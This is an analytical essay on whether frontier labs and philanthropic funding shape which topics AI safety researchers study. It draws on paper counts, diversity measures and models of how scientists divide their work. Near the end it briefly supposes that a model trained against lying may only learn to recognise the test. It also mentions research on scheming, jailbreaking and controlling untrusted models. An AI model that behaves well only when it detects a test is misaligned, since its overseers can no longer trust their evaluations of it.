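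This explanation accounts well for the field's broad concerns, such as catastrophe and systems more capable than people, but less well for why researchers took up a particular method in a particular year. Philanthropists had favored interpretability for some time, but it was Anthropic that published the paper on the Jacobian lens, which outsiders were extending within weeks. Philanthropists may have had more influence over which subjects researchers entered, and the labs more influence over the work they did within those subjects.

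Effective altruism and the labs are hard to separate because the same people belong to both. In the abstract of a talk at Princeton CITP, Ahmed describes the community's members as dispersed through the technology industry, academia and policy organizations. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Samuel Bowman received one of the 2022 alignment grants while at New York University and later joined Anthropic. An effective altruism website advertises Anthropic's fellowship under the title *AI Safety Fellow*. If effective altruism helped to form the labs' priorities, some of what looks like the labs' influence on outsiders began with the movement.

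### Lab fortunes enter philanthropy

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The money its staff and founders have promised to charity could exceed anything the older funders have. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Coefficient Giving has directed just over $8 billion since 2014 to all its causes, from malaria to animal welfare.

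Canelakes (2026) describes three sources of new money in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Anthropic has given 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, to a fund that it owns. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they give, which could add another $53 billion. The seven cofounders have promised 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but the company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing.

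Safety nonprofits may receive little from Anthropic's fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because that work also has commercial value, and suggests that the fund might support traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people. Employees' donations probably matter more to the field. If 1 percent of their pledges and the matching shares went to AI safety, the field would receive about $760 million, some 20 times the Alignment Project's budget.

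An Anthropic employee's donation is hard to classify as either lab influence or philanthropy. The employee, not the company's managers, chooses the recipient, although the company may supply three quarters of the donated shares. But she knows the field through her colleagues, and her fortune depends on the company. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a forum essay, predicts that shared information, friends, advisers and financial interests will lead such donors toward similar causes even without coordination. The essay concedes that Anthropic's staff hold diverse views and that some may fund the company's critics, as some employees of drug companies do. It also names growing government funding as a counterweight.

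Donors disagree about how much their shares affect their judgment. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader argued that people who influence risk assessment at AI companies should ideally sell their stock. An Anthropic employee replied that owning equity did not affect their decisions much, and that the good they could do with the money was worth the conflict. Moskovitz and Tuna, who were early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but this did not satisfy every critic. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization because it serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone doesn't show that, since a funder can also turn down a protest group because it doubts that protests work.

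Groups that evaluate the labs have the most to lose if the public thinks lab money influences them. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review the company. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It told Transformer that it had usually been stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large labs. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from lab employees. Transformer has its own stake in this because Coefficient Giving is its main funder, a fact it disclosed.

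Coefficient Giving says it does not want to remain so dominant. In October 2025 it admitted that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Anthropic's employees could help correct them, but many are busy, and Coefficient also advises wealthy donors on where to give. If the employees follow its advice, the field will have many more donors, but the people choosing projects will hold about the same range of opinions. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027, so the first large set of grants that could test the essay's prediction is some months away.

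## Has safety research become less diverse? What the counts show

If grants, jobs and model access draw outside researchers toward the labs' subjects, published papers should show it. Several teams have counted papers by topic and found that the mix of topics in safety research has changed a great deal since 2020, mainly because new subjects grew very fast while at least one older subject stayed the same size. It is much harder to determine how much of this change the labs caused.

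### How to measure diversity

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) describes three components of research diversity. Variety is the number of topics, balance is how evenly the papers divide among them, and disparity is how much the topics differ. Ten subjects ranging from game theory to law have more disparity than ten ways of jailbreaking a chatbot.

Shannon entropy combines variety and balance:

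H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i. H is zero when all papers are on the same topic, and highest when all topics have equal shares. It is easier to picture 2^H, the number of equally popular topics that would give the same entropy.

An invented field with four topics shows how the measure behaves when one of them takes off.

| | Papers in year 1 | Papers in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
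| Topic A | 25 (25%) | 30 (10%) |
| Topic B | 25 (25%) | 30 (10%) |
| Topic C | 25 (25%) | 30 (10%) |
| Topic D | 25 (25%) | 210 (70%) |
| Entropy (H) | 2.00 | 1.36 |
| Equivalent number of equal topics (2^H) | 4.0 | 2.6 |

Every topic gained papers, and nobody had to leave topic A, but by this measure the field lost more than a third of its diversity. Whether that matters depends on what one is worried about. More people work on topic A than before, so its problems are no more neglected, but a student who picks up a paper at random is now much less likely to read about them.

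Unlike entropy, the Rao-Stirling index accounts for disparity, which is how different the topics are from one another. It sums pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ over all pairs of topics, where dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j. Klinger and his coauthors treated topics as close if they often appeared in the same papers.

### AI research before ChatGPT

Klinger and colleagues studied AI research in general, using papers posted to arXiv up to August 2020. They identified more than 550 usable topics with software that groups words by how they occur together. Both the balance of topics and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread to new uses. They then leveled off around 2017, though some of the researchers' checks found a slight decline after that.

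They also compared papers with a company author and papers without one. A larger collection will usually contain more topics, so they drew random samples of 1,000 papers from each group. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. But some leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford, were also among the narrowest organizations for their size, so a narrow range of topics is not unique to companies.

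Companies accounted for less than a fifth of participation in AI research, so they could have narrowed the whole field only by changing what other people worked on. Klinger and colleagues thought it plausible that companies had done this, but they called their analysis descriptive and did not claim to have shown it.

### Agent foundations, from 17.6 percent to 0.6

The most detailed count of safety topics is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026). Silva and Oduro mainly wanted to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and they found that it almost never does. They collected 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. They then used language models to identify 2,182 safety papers from their titles and abstracts and sort them into 19 subjects in seven groups.

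Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that have goals and make decisions, fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9 to 32.5 percent. Meanwhile, research on attacking, testing and constraining models rose from 18 to 60 percent.

The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, so the percentages alone can suggest that researchers abandoned theory when the paper counts do not.

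| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 | 417 |
| Attacks, defenses, alignment training and evaluations | 6 | about 770 |
| Agent foundations | 6 | 8 |
| Oversight of AI by AI, multi-agent safety, governance | 3 | about 90 |

The number of agent foundations papers barely changed while the safety field grew 38-fold. The ten conferences accepted 37 of them in six years, or about six a year, and in 2025 only about one safety paper in 160 was on agent foundations. But the 2020 share is a poor baseline, because moving a single paper into or out of the category would change it by three percentage points. Silva and Oduro mark the shares as unstable in any year with fewer than 50 safety papers.

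If each of the four rows above counts as one topic, the papers became less evenly divided, and the equivalent number of equally sized topics fell from 3.2 to 2.4. But the second row combines three of the original seven groups, and the last row combines two. If all seven are kept separate, the number rises from at most 4.1 in 2020 to about 4.7 in 2025, assuming the papers in the combined rows were split among their groups in 2025 in the same proportions as over the whole six years. Whether the field appears to be narrowing or broadening therefore depends on whether an attack on a model and a method of training it count as one topic or two.

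The safety papers used a narrow range of methods. About 94 percent relied on automated metrics, and about 1 percent studied people. Only 11 percent mentioned any harm that AI does to people or social groups. That share was almost the same in 2020–22 as in 2023–25, so safety research was already narrow in this respect before it grew.

### What conference papers leave out

Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were about controlling untrusted models, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. These are central subjects for Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, so the count must be missing much independent research. It covers only the conferences' main tracks and excludes workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and forum posts. A theorist who has stopped submitting to conferences and now posts on the Alignment Forum would appear to have left the field.

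Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, tried to fix this by adding preprints from 35 safety labs and individual researchers to a collection of reviewed papers. They described the resulting 1,780 safety papers using 56 categories of risk and 70 categories of remedy, from jailbreaking to the mathematical foundations of agents. This shows considerable variety, but not how evenly the papers are spread across the categories. Any such collection also depends on whose websites the researchers thought to search.

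Conference counts can also change because researchers submit their work elsewhere. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), language researchers published about 80 percent of their papers at specialist language conferences until 2020, but only 63 percent by 2025. The share at general machine learning conferences rose from about 4 to 31 percent. Counting only the general conferences would therefore overstate the growth of interest in language, since some of the increase came from the same people changing venue. Silva and Oduro included both kinds of conference, so this is less of a problem for their counts.

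The definition of safety matters even more. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) classified papers from many of the same conferences as Silva and Oduro, but used a broader definition that included most work on making models robust. Silva and Oduro checked 1,882 of the papers it classified as safety research and counted only 27 percent as safety. The two studies agreed on 81 percent of the ethics papers.

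One of Silva and Oduro's rules probably inflates the change over time. They count research on adversarial attacks as safety if the target is a language model or an agent, but as ordinary reliability research if the target is a narrow image classifier. They would therefore count someone who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 as new to safety, though her research question had hardly changed. Some of the growth in attack and defense papers must come from researchers like this.

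Standardized wording can make research look less diverse than it is. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured how much vocabulary differs between scientific papers. Health and life science papers seemed to become much more alike after 2022, when language models were coming into wide use. But journals had also been standardizing their formats, and much of the increase in similarity disappeared once the researchers removed 105 stock phrases. Physics and mathematics showed practically no change. Computer science did converge on deep learning and generative AI.

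### Do companies and universities study the same things?

Narrowing and convergence are different, and one can happen without the other. Suppose labs study only interpretability, outsiders study only governance, and the two groups publish equally often. If each group later divides its work equally between the two subjects, they have fully converged, but the field as a whole is as diverse as before. To test for convergence, we need to compare the two groups' work.

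*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The companies increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release. Research on ethics and bias came mostly from the universities.

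They also searched all the papers for keywords linked to risks that arise once people are using a product. The table shows some of the results as percentages of each group's generative AI papers. For joint papers, they divided credit according to the number of authors from each institution.

| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
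| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behavior | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |

University researchers were nearly three times as likely as company researchers to write about misinformation, while companies gave twice as much attention to hallucinations and coding errors, which annoy paying customers. Across the full list of such risks, the gap was smaller, with 6 percent of university papers and 4 percent of company papers addressing them. Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' neglect on commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. Commercial incentives don't as easily explain why universities did only slightly better. Outsiders also lack data on how people use AI products, because the companies don't share it.

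These results are evidence against full convergence, at least up to early 2025. They are weaker evidence about independent safety research, because the study left out nonprofits and startups and chose universities that work closely with industry. It also excluded system cards, where companies report many of their tests for misuse, so it may understate how much safety work the companies do.

In AI research more broadly, Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, found that academic papers still covered a more diverse set of topics than company papers. The study covered about 9,250 papers with public code in four areas of AI, including computer vision and language processing, and the difference appeared in all four. Because there were more academic papers, Houssard repeatedly drew samples of equal size and averaged their entropies, a measure of topic diversity.

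Papers that academics wrote with company researchers were the exception, since their topics resembled those of company-only papers. Houssard concludes that if academic research is converging on industry's, it is doing so through these mixed teams. The company partners may have changed what the academics worked on, but companies are also likely to pick academics who already study what they care about, which would produce the same pattern.

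### Language models arrived at the same time

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, in the middle of the period most of these studies cover. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords. That number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The conferences also accepted eight times as many papers overall in 2025 as in 2017.

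Older subjects fared much as agent foundations did. Machine translation, once a mainstay of the language conference ACL, peaked there at 64 papers in 2019 and has been roughly flat since 2022, so its share has fallen steeply. Work on diffusion models, best known for generating images, grew almost as suddenly as work on language models, from about 128 papers in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. It is hard to attribute that growth to any lab's safety agenda. AI researchers evidently crowd into a promising new technology whether or not anyone tells them it matters for safety.

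Estimates of how much research is about language models again depend on how papers are counted. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) found that by 2024, more than 60 percent of papers at the main language conferences were about language models, as were about 20 percent at machine learning conferences. Khanbayov and Kurban attached the topic "large language models" to only 447 of ACL's 4,547 papers in 2025, or about 10 percent. Their software picked out a few key phrases for each paper, so it would miss many papers that use a language model to study something else.

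The timing of the shift in safety topics fits the arrival of language models. The number of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's collection rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Silva and Oduro attribute the growth of red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), alignment training and safeguards to the spread of chat models. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, found a similar turning point. After mid-2023, bias and other social topics lost share, while technical concerns such as hallucination and alignment had risen and then leveled off.

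Frontier labs caused the shift in the sense that they made many of these models. But releasing ChatGPT would have set off much of this rush even if OpenAI had never employed a safety researcher, because millions of people, including students, suddenly had a chatbot they could try to jailbreak without any lab's encouragement.

The field's growth makes any further influence from the labs harder to see. The 34 safety papers published in 2020 equal less than 3 percent of the number published in 2025. Even if everyone who wrote the 2020 papers had kept to the same subject, the shares would have changed almost as much, because newcomers wrote nearly all the later papers. Many newcomers probably came from other parts of machine learning, where they had learned to train models and improve scores, and conference reviewers knew how to judge such work. Proofs about idealized agents have no benchmark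 to beat, so they may have done badly at conferences for reasons that have little to do with Anthropic or OpenAI.

### A study that could measure lab influence

A better test would start from a lab's announcement, unexpected by outsiders, that it is taking up or dropping a topic. Researchers could count new outside projects on that topic before and after the announcement, and compare the change with that in similar topics the announcement didn't mention. The comparison topics should involve language models to the same degree, suit the same conferences and have been growing at the same rate. Then the arrival of language models, the influx of newcomers and the tastes of reviewers should affect all the topics about equally.

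Suppose, to invent some numbers, that outsiders started 20 projects a month on the lab's topic before the announcement and 32 a month afterwards, while the comparison topics went from 20 to 26. Then

effect = (32 / 20) / (26 / 20) = 1.23

so outsiders started 23 percent more projects than they would have if the topic had grown like the others.

That figure would be too high if the announcement drew people away from the comparison topics. If three of the 32 monthly projects came from researchers who would otherwise have chosen a comparison topic, those topics would have reached 29 without the announcement, and the real effect would be an increase of about 10 percent (32/29). Comparison topics that draw on different people would reduce this problem, but they are also less likely to have the same trend.

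The study should count projects by when they start rather than when the papers appear, with the first code upload as a reasonable estimate of the start date. It should also separate people with lab funding, lab coauthors or a past fellowship from people with no such ties. If only the first group changed topic, money and contacts would be a likelier explanation than the lab's example. Some outsiders with friends at the lab might hear the news early and change topic before the announcement, which would make its effect look smaller.

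Few lab announcements make it possible to separate a lab's influence from the effect of new results or tools. When DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, it also published disappointing results that would have discouraged other researchers no matter who had found them. Anthropic's paper on the Jacobian lens introduced a tool that made follow-up work easier. OpenAI's decision to disband its Superalignment team in May 2024 may be more useful, because it does not seem to have followed from any new result about weak-to-strong generalization, the question the team favored most. If outside work on that question then fell behind work on similar topics, the lab's support had probably been sustaining it, though it could be hard to tell whether researchers had been following the lab's example or hoping for another grant.

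One announcement would prove little, since any topic can have a good or bad year, so the test would need several dozen. Researchers could also run it on surprising results from outside the labs, such as emergent misalignment, to see whether other outsiders respond as strongly. The labs' position matters only to the extent that their announcements influence more people than equally striking results from elsewhere.

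Another approach, suggested by Klinger and colleagues, is to follow individual researchers and see whether their topics change after they start collaborating with a company or join one. For Houssard's mixed teams, this would show whether the academics changed topic only after they began writing with a company.

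## When crowding onto one problem helps or harms

If a study like that did show that labs draw outsiders to their own topics, this could still be good for the field. When one approach is much more promising than the others, most researchers should probably work on it. Philosophers and economists have built simple mathematical models to work out how many researchers are too many for one approach, and whether scientists who want credit will divide up the work sensibly without being told to.

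### Kitcher's case for ambition

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. They all choose crystallography because everyone agrees it gives any one chemist the better chance. But if it doesn't work on this molecule, they all fail, and the group would have done better if a few of them had tried guessing.

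In a neighboring country, the chemists care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of getting the prize. Once crystallography becomes crowded, a chemist can improve her chances by switching to the weaker method, which has fewer people to compete with. Selfish chemists therefore spread themselves over both methods. Kitcher shows that if both methods respond quickly to extra workers, the number using the better one settles near

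p₁N / (p₁ + p₂)

where N is the number of chemists, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances of success that the two methods would have with unlimited workers. If these are 0.6 and 0.3, about two thirds of the chemists will use the better method.

Kitcher also gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to show that continents could not move, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks this was good for geology even if du Toit was being unreasonable.

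*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) extends this argument to defend the rule that whoever makes a discovery first gets all the credit. Strevens treats the rule as a way to allocate researchers among competing programs, and argues that it works especially well when a second success would add little to the first.

### Ten researchers and two methods

An invented example shows how well credit-seeking can work, and how a famous lab might disrupt it. Ten researchers each choose method A or method B. If n of them choose A and m choose B, then

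chance that A succeeds = 0.6 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

chance that B succeeds = 0.3 × (1 − 0.7ᵐ)

Each extra person helps less than the one before. Assume the two methods succeed or fail independently, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B), where A and B are the two chances above. A successful method earns 100 points of credit, split equally among the people working on it, even if the other method also succeeds. Everyone knows these numbers and wants as much credit as possible.

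| Researchers on A and B | Chance that at least one method succeeds | Expected points for each person on A | Expected points for each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 63.7% | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| 7 and 3 | 63.9% | 7.9 | 6.6 |
| 8 and 2 | 63.2% | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| 9 and 1 | 61.4% | 6.4 | 9.0 |
| 10 and 0 | 58.3% | 5.8 | – |

The best split is seven people on A and three on B, but it won't last, because someone on B expects 6.6 points and could get 7.1 by becoming the eighth person on A. Once the split is 8 and 2, nobody can gain by moving. A ends up with one more person than is best because the eighth person gets an eighth of the credit for A while raising its chance of success by only 1.5 percentage points. The group still does almost as well as it could.

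Suppose a famous lab backs A, so readers and employers give a success on B only half as much credit. The first person to try B would expect 4.5 points, less than the 5.8 she would get as one of ten on A, so all ten choose A and the chance of success falls to 58.3 percent. Nobody will choose B unless a success there earns at least 65 percent as much credit as a success on A. A philanthropist could produce the best split by making a success on B worth between 8 and 38 percent more than one on A.

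But a lab's fame could also drive outsiders away from its topic. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, point out that individual scientists decide whom to credit, and each tends to choose whichever discoverer she hears about first. James Sakoda published a computer model of segregation one issue before Thomas Schelling did in the same journal, but most people know it as Schelling's model. When Rubin and Schneider simulated how news of a double discovery spreads, the better-connected scientists usually had the advantage. They suggest that less established researchers might therefore choose a less promising program with fewer well-connected people in it.

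Suppose in the example that work on B earns full credit, but outsiders working on A get only half because people attribute the rest to the lab. The ten then split evenly between A and B, and their chance of success is 62.4 percent. A lab that takes credit from outsiders on its own topic treats them unfairly, but in this example it harms the research less than a lab that makes other topics unfashionable.

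The example rewards the smaller group more than a strict priority rule would. If only the first method to succeed earned credit, and each was equally likely to be first when both succeeded, just one person would choose B and the chance of success would be 61.4 percent. Whether winner-takes-all credit helps therefore depends on details such as how the winners share it.

Real researchers don't know their chances this precisely. Weisberg, in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, compares possible research approaches to points in an unmapped landscape, where scientists learn how good each one is only by exploring. A lab's backing may be evidence of how good an approach is, so researchers who follow it aren't always just seeking credit.

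### When everyone should choose the same method

The example assumes that the first few people on a method make the most difference. Some projects need a large team before they get anywhere, and Kitcher also considers this case. Using one of his formulas, replace 1 − 0.7ⁿ for each method with

(3n² − 0.2n³) / 100

where n is the number of people on that method. Three people now achieve only 22 percent of a method's potential, five achieve half and ten achieve all of it. If everything else stays the same, the best plan is to put all ten researchers on A, which gives a 60 percent chance of success. The earlier best split of 7 and 3 gives only 50 percent.

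A famous lab can help here. Suppose all ten researchers start on B, which has a 30 percent chance of success. Each expects 3 points, and anyone who moved to A alone would expect only 1.7, so no one has a reason to move. If the lab's backing for A halves the credit for B, a researcher gains by moving to A, and everyone else soon follows. Kitcher suggests that the head of a laboratory can solve the same problem by moving several people at once. If three researchers moved to A together, each would expect 4.3 points.

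Crowding onto one problem is easier to defend when the work takes a good deal of engineering before anyone can learn much. Training autoencoders on Claude was probably work of this kind, whereas testing whether autoencoders also gave good scores on random networks didn't take as much engineering.

It also matters whether the methods can fail for the same reason. If B could succeed only where A also succeeded, nobody should work on B. If only one of the methods can be right, as Kitcher assumes to simplify the algebra, the best split in the original example becomes 6 and 4. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, note that basic research sometimes has only one right approach, so one project's success may make another's less likely. By contrast, two interpretability methods that both assume a network's activity divides into understandable parts may fail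 together, so adding the second would provide less insurance than it seems to.

### When one competitor is much stronger

The ten researchers in the example were equally able. In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) model a race between scientists with different amounts of "scientific capital", which includes skill, equipment, money and contacts. A scientist's chance of winning equals her share of all the capital in the race. She also has to pay a fixed cost to enter and give up other work until somebody wins. Her expected gain is

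(V − xd) × h/H − F

where V is the prize, d is the difficulty of the problem, h is her capital, H is the total capital of everyone in the race, and F is the fixed cost. The work she gives up is worth x for each unit of her capital per unit of time.

In one of their examples, V is 20, x is 1, d is 5 and F is 4. A scientist should then enter only if she will have at least 27 percent of the capital in the race. Alice has 10 units of capital, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. Alice and Bob enter, but Carol stays out because she would expect to lose 0.84.

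Now suppose Alice's capital rises to 14. Bob has just over 26 percent of the total, so he stays out too, and the capital in the race falls from 15 units to 14. Because the expected time to a solution is d/H, making the strongest competitor a little stronger means the problem takes 7 percent longer to solve. If Alice had 100 units, she would solve the problem much sooner alone than she and Bob did together. But then everyone would depend on Alice, and nobody else would have done the work needed to check her answer.

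Bergstrom and colleagues also find that publishing partial results can slow research down. In another example, two microbiologists work on a problem with two stages. If they can publish the first stage separately, the weaker one drops out before the second stage, because his chance of winning no longer justifies the cost of starting it. If they can publish only a complete solution, he stays, they finish slightly sooner on average, and the value to society rises from 51.03 to 55.28.

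This may be an argument against labs publishing early notes on unfinished work. But the result depends on the cost of starting the second stage. The weaker scientist drops out at a cost of 6 but stays at a cost of 5. Labs often publish code or tools that lower this cost, as happened with the Jacobian lens, so their early releases may attract more people than they discourage.

### Can scientists share results too quickly?

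Zollman (2007) found a different problem with openness, using simulated scientists who choose between two treatments. They know that the old one works 50 percent of the time. The new one works 50.1 percent of the time, but they know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than the old one. In each round, every scientist gives her preferred treatment to 1,000 patients, then updates her opinion using her own results and those of her contacts.

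Scientists who use the old treatment learn nothing about the new one. If an unlucky run of results leads them all to abandon the new treatment, nobody will collect the evidence that would show their mistake. This is more likely when all the scientists see all the results. When each hears from only two others, fewer give up at once after an unlucky run, and someone is more likely to keep testing. These less connected groups learn more slowly but are right more often.

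The history of peptic ulcers illustrates the danger. In 1954 the prominent gastroenterologist Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers gave up the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, although the Greek doctor John Lykoudis treated patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with success. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the theory in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

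*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with other numbers and found that his result holds only under fairly narrow conditions. With ten scientists, the advantage of limited contact disappeared once the new treatment worked at least 52.5 percent of the time. With 100 scientists and the original success rate of 50.1 percent, fully connected groups reached the right answer 99.12 percent of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Groups in which each scientist had two contacts were always right, but they took 1,977 rounds.

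Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, changed other assumptions and concluded that the effect of more contact depends heavily on the circumstances. Zollman's weaker claim from 2010, that a group does better if its members disagree for a while before settling on an answer, still stands. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that members can do this without ignoring one another's data. Stubbornness, or a rule requiring more evidence before anyone drops a theory, would also prolong disagreement.

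What scientists tell each other also matters. *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad, 2025) compared simulated groups of scientists who shared their evidence, averaged their beliefs, or only announced whether they believed a hypothesis. Sharing evidence or averaging beliefs generally worked better than not communicating. Announcing beliefs generally worked worse, because the simulated scientists treated each announcement as a new experiment.

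When DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, it gave outsiders both experimental evidence and news of its decision. A researcher could learn something about one task by studying the failed experiment, but dropping autoencoders just because DeepMind had cut back meant treating the decision itself as evidence. If others then copied that researcher, the same experiment would have been counted several times.

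### Neglected questions or second opinions?

These models give outsiders a good reason to avoid what the labs are doing. Suppose that, in the original example, a lab already has ten researchers on A and shares what they learn. If all ten outsiders also work on A, the chance that at least one method succeeds is 60 percent. If two work on A and eight on B, the chance is 71 percent, the highest they can achieve.

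The economist Robin Hanson makes a more general case against duplication in *The Function of Prizes*. If several people independently make the same discovery at the same time, progress would have been nearly the same without any one of them. He calls this "a waste, not a triumph" and would reward only substantial extra contributions, to give researchers a reason to coordinate their topics. Thibodeau's plan for an automated safety organization outside the labs is also meant to cover work that labs would neglect, but its supporters don't think outsiders should leave a topic just because a lab works on it. Few people want labs to be the only ones doing interpretability or safety testing.

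Hanson concedes that repeating work is more useful for experiments than for mathematics. Romero (2017) goes much further in *Novelty versus Replicability*, arguing that Kitcher's and Strevens's defense of credit-seeking depends on strong assumptions about whether findings would hold up if repeated. Kitcher, for instance, assumes that everyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. If they can't, a reward system that gives second place little or nothing will discourage the work that would find the mistakes.

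Hanson and Romero wrote about science in general, but Romero's objection seems especially serious for AI safety. If a training method stops a model from lying on a test, the model may have become honest, or it may only have learned to recognize the test. *On closed-door AI safety research* also defends repeating labs' experiments.

A check is worth more when the first report comes from a company with something to sell. Suppose, to invent some more numbers, that half of all new safety methods work. An impartial team would report success for 90 percent of the methods that work and 10 percent of those that don't. A lab testing its own product also reports success for 90 percent of the methods that work, but for 50 percent of those that don't, because it tries more tests and publishes the flattering ones. After a favorable report from the lab, the chance that the method works is

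(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

If an impartial team had reported the same success, the chance that the method works would be 90 percent instead of 64. If a second, impartial team then repeated the work and also reported success, the chance would rise by 30 points for the lab's method, to 94 percent, but by only 9 points for the impartial team's, to 99 percent. This matters even if the lab is honest. METR found that the reasons Anthropic published for a conclusion about its own risks did not adequately support that conclusion. A lab has less reason to exaggerate bad news about its own model, so outsiders can more safely spend their time on something other than checking it.

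Outsiders don't need to crowd onto this kind of checking either. In the example, a second successful check would add only 5 points to the chance that the lab's method works, raising it from 94 to 99 percent. Unless the next team has a different kind of test, it would probably do more good by working on a question that nobody has studied.
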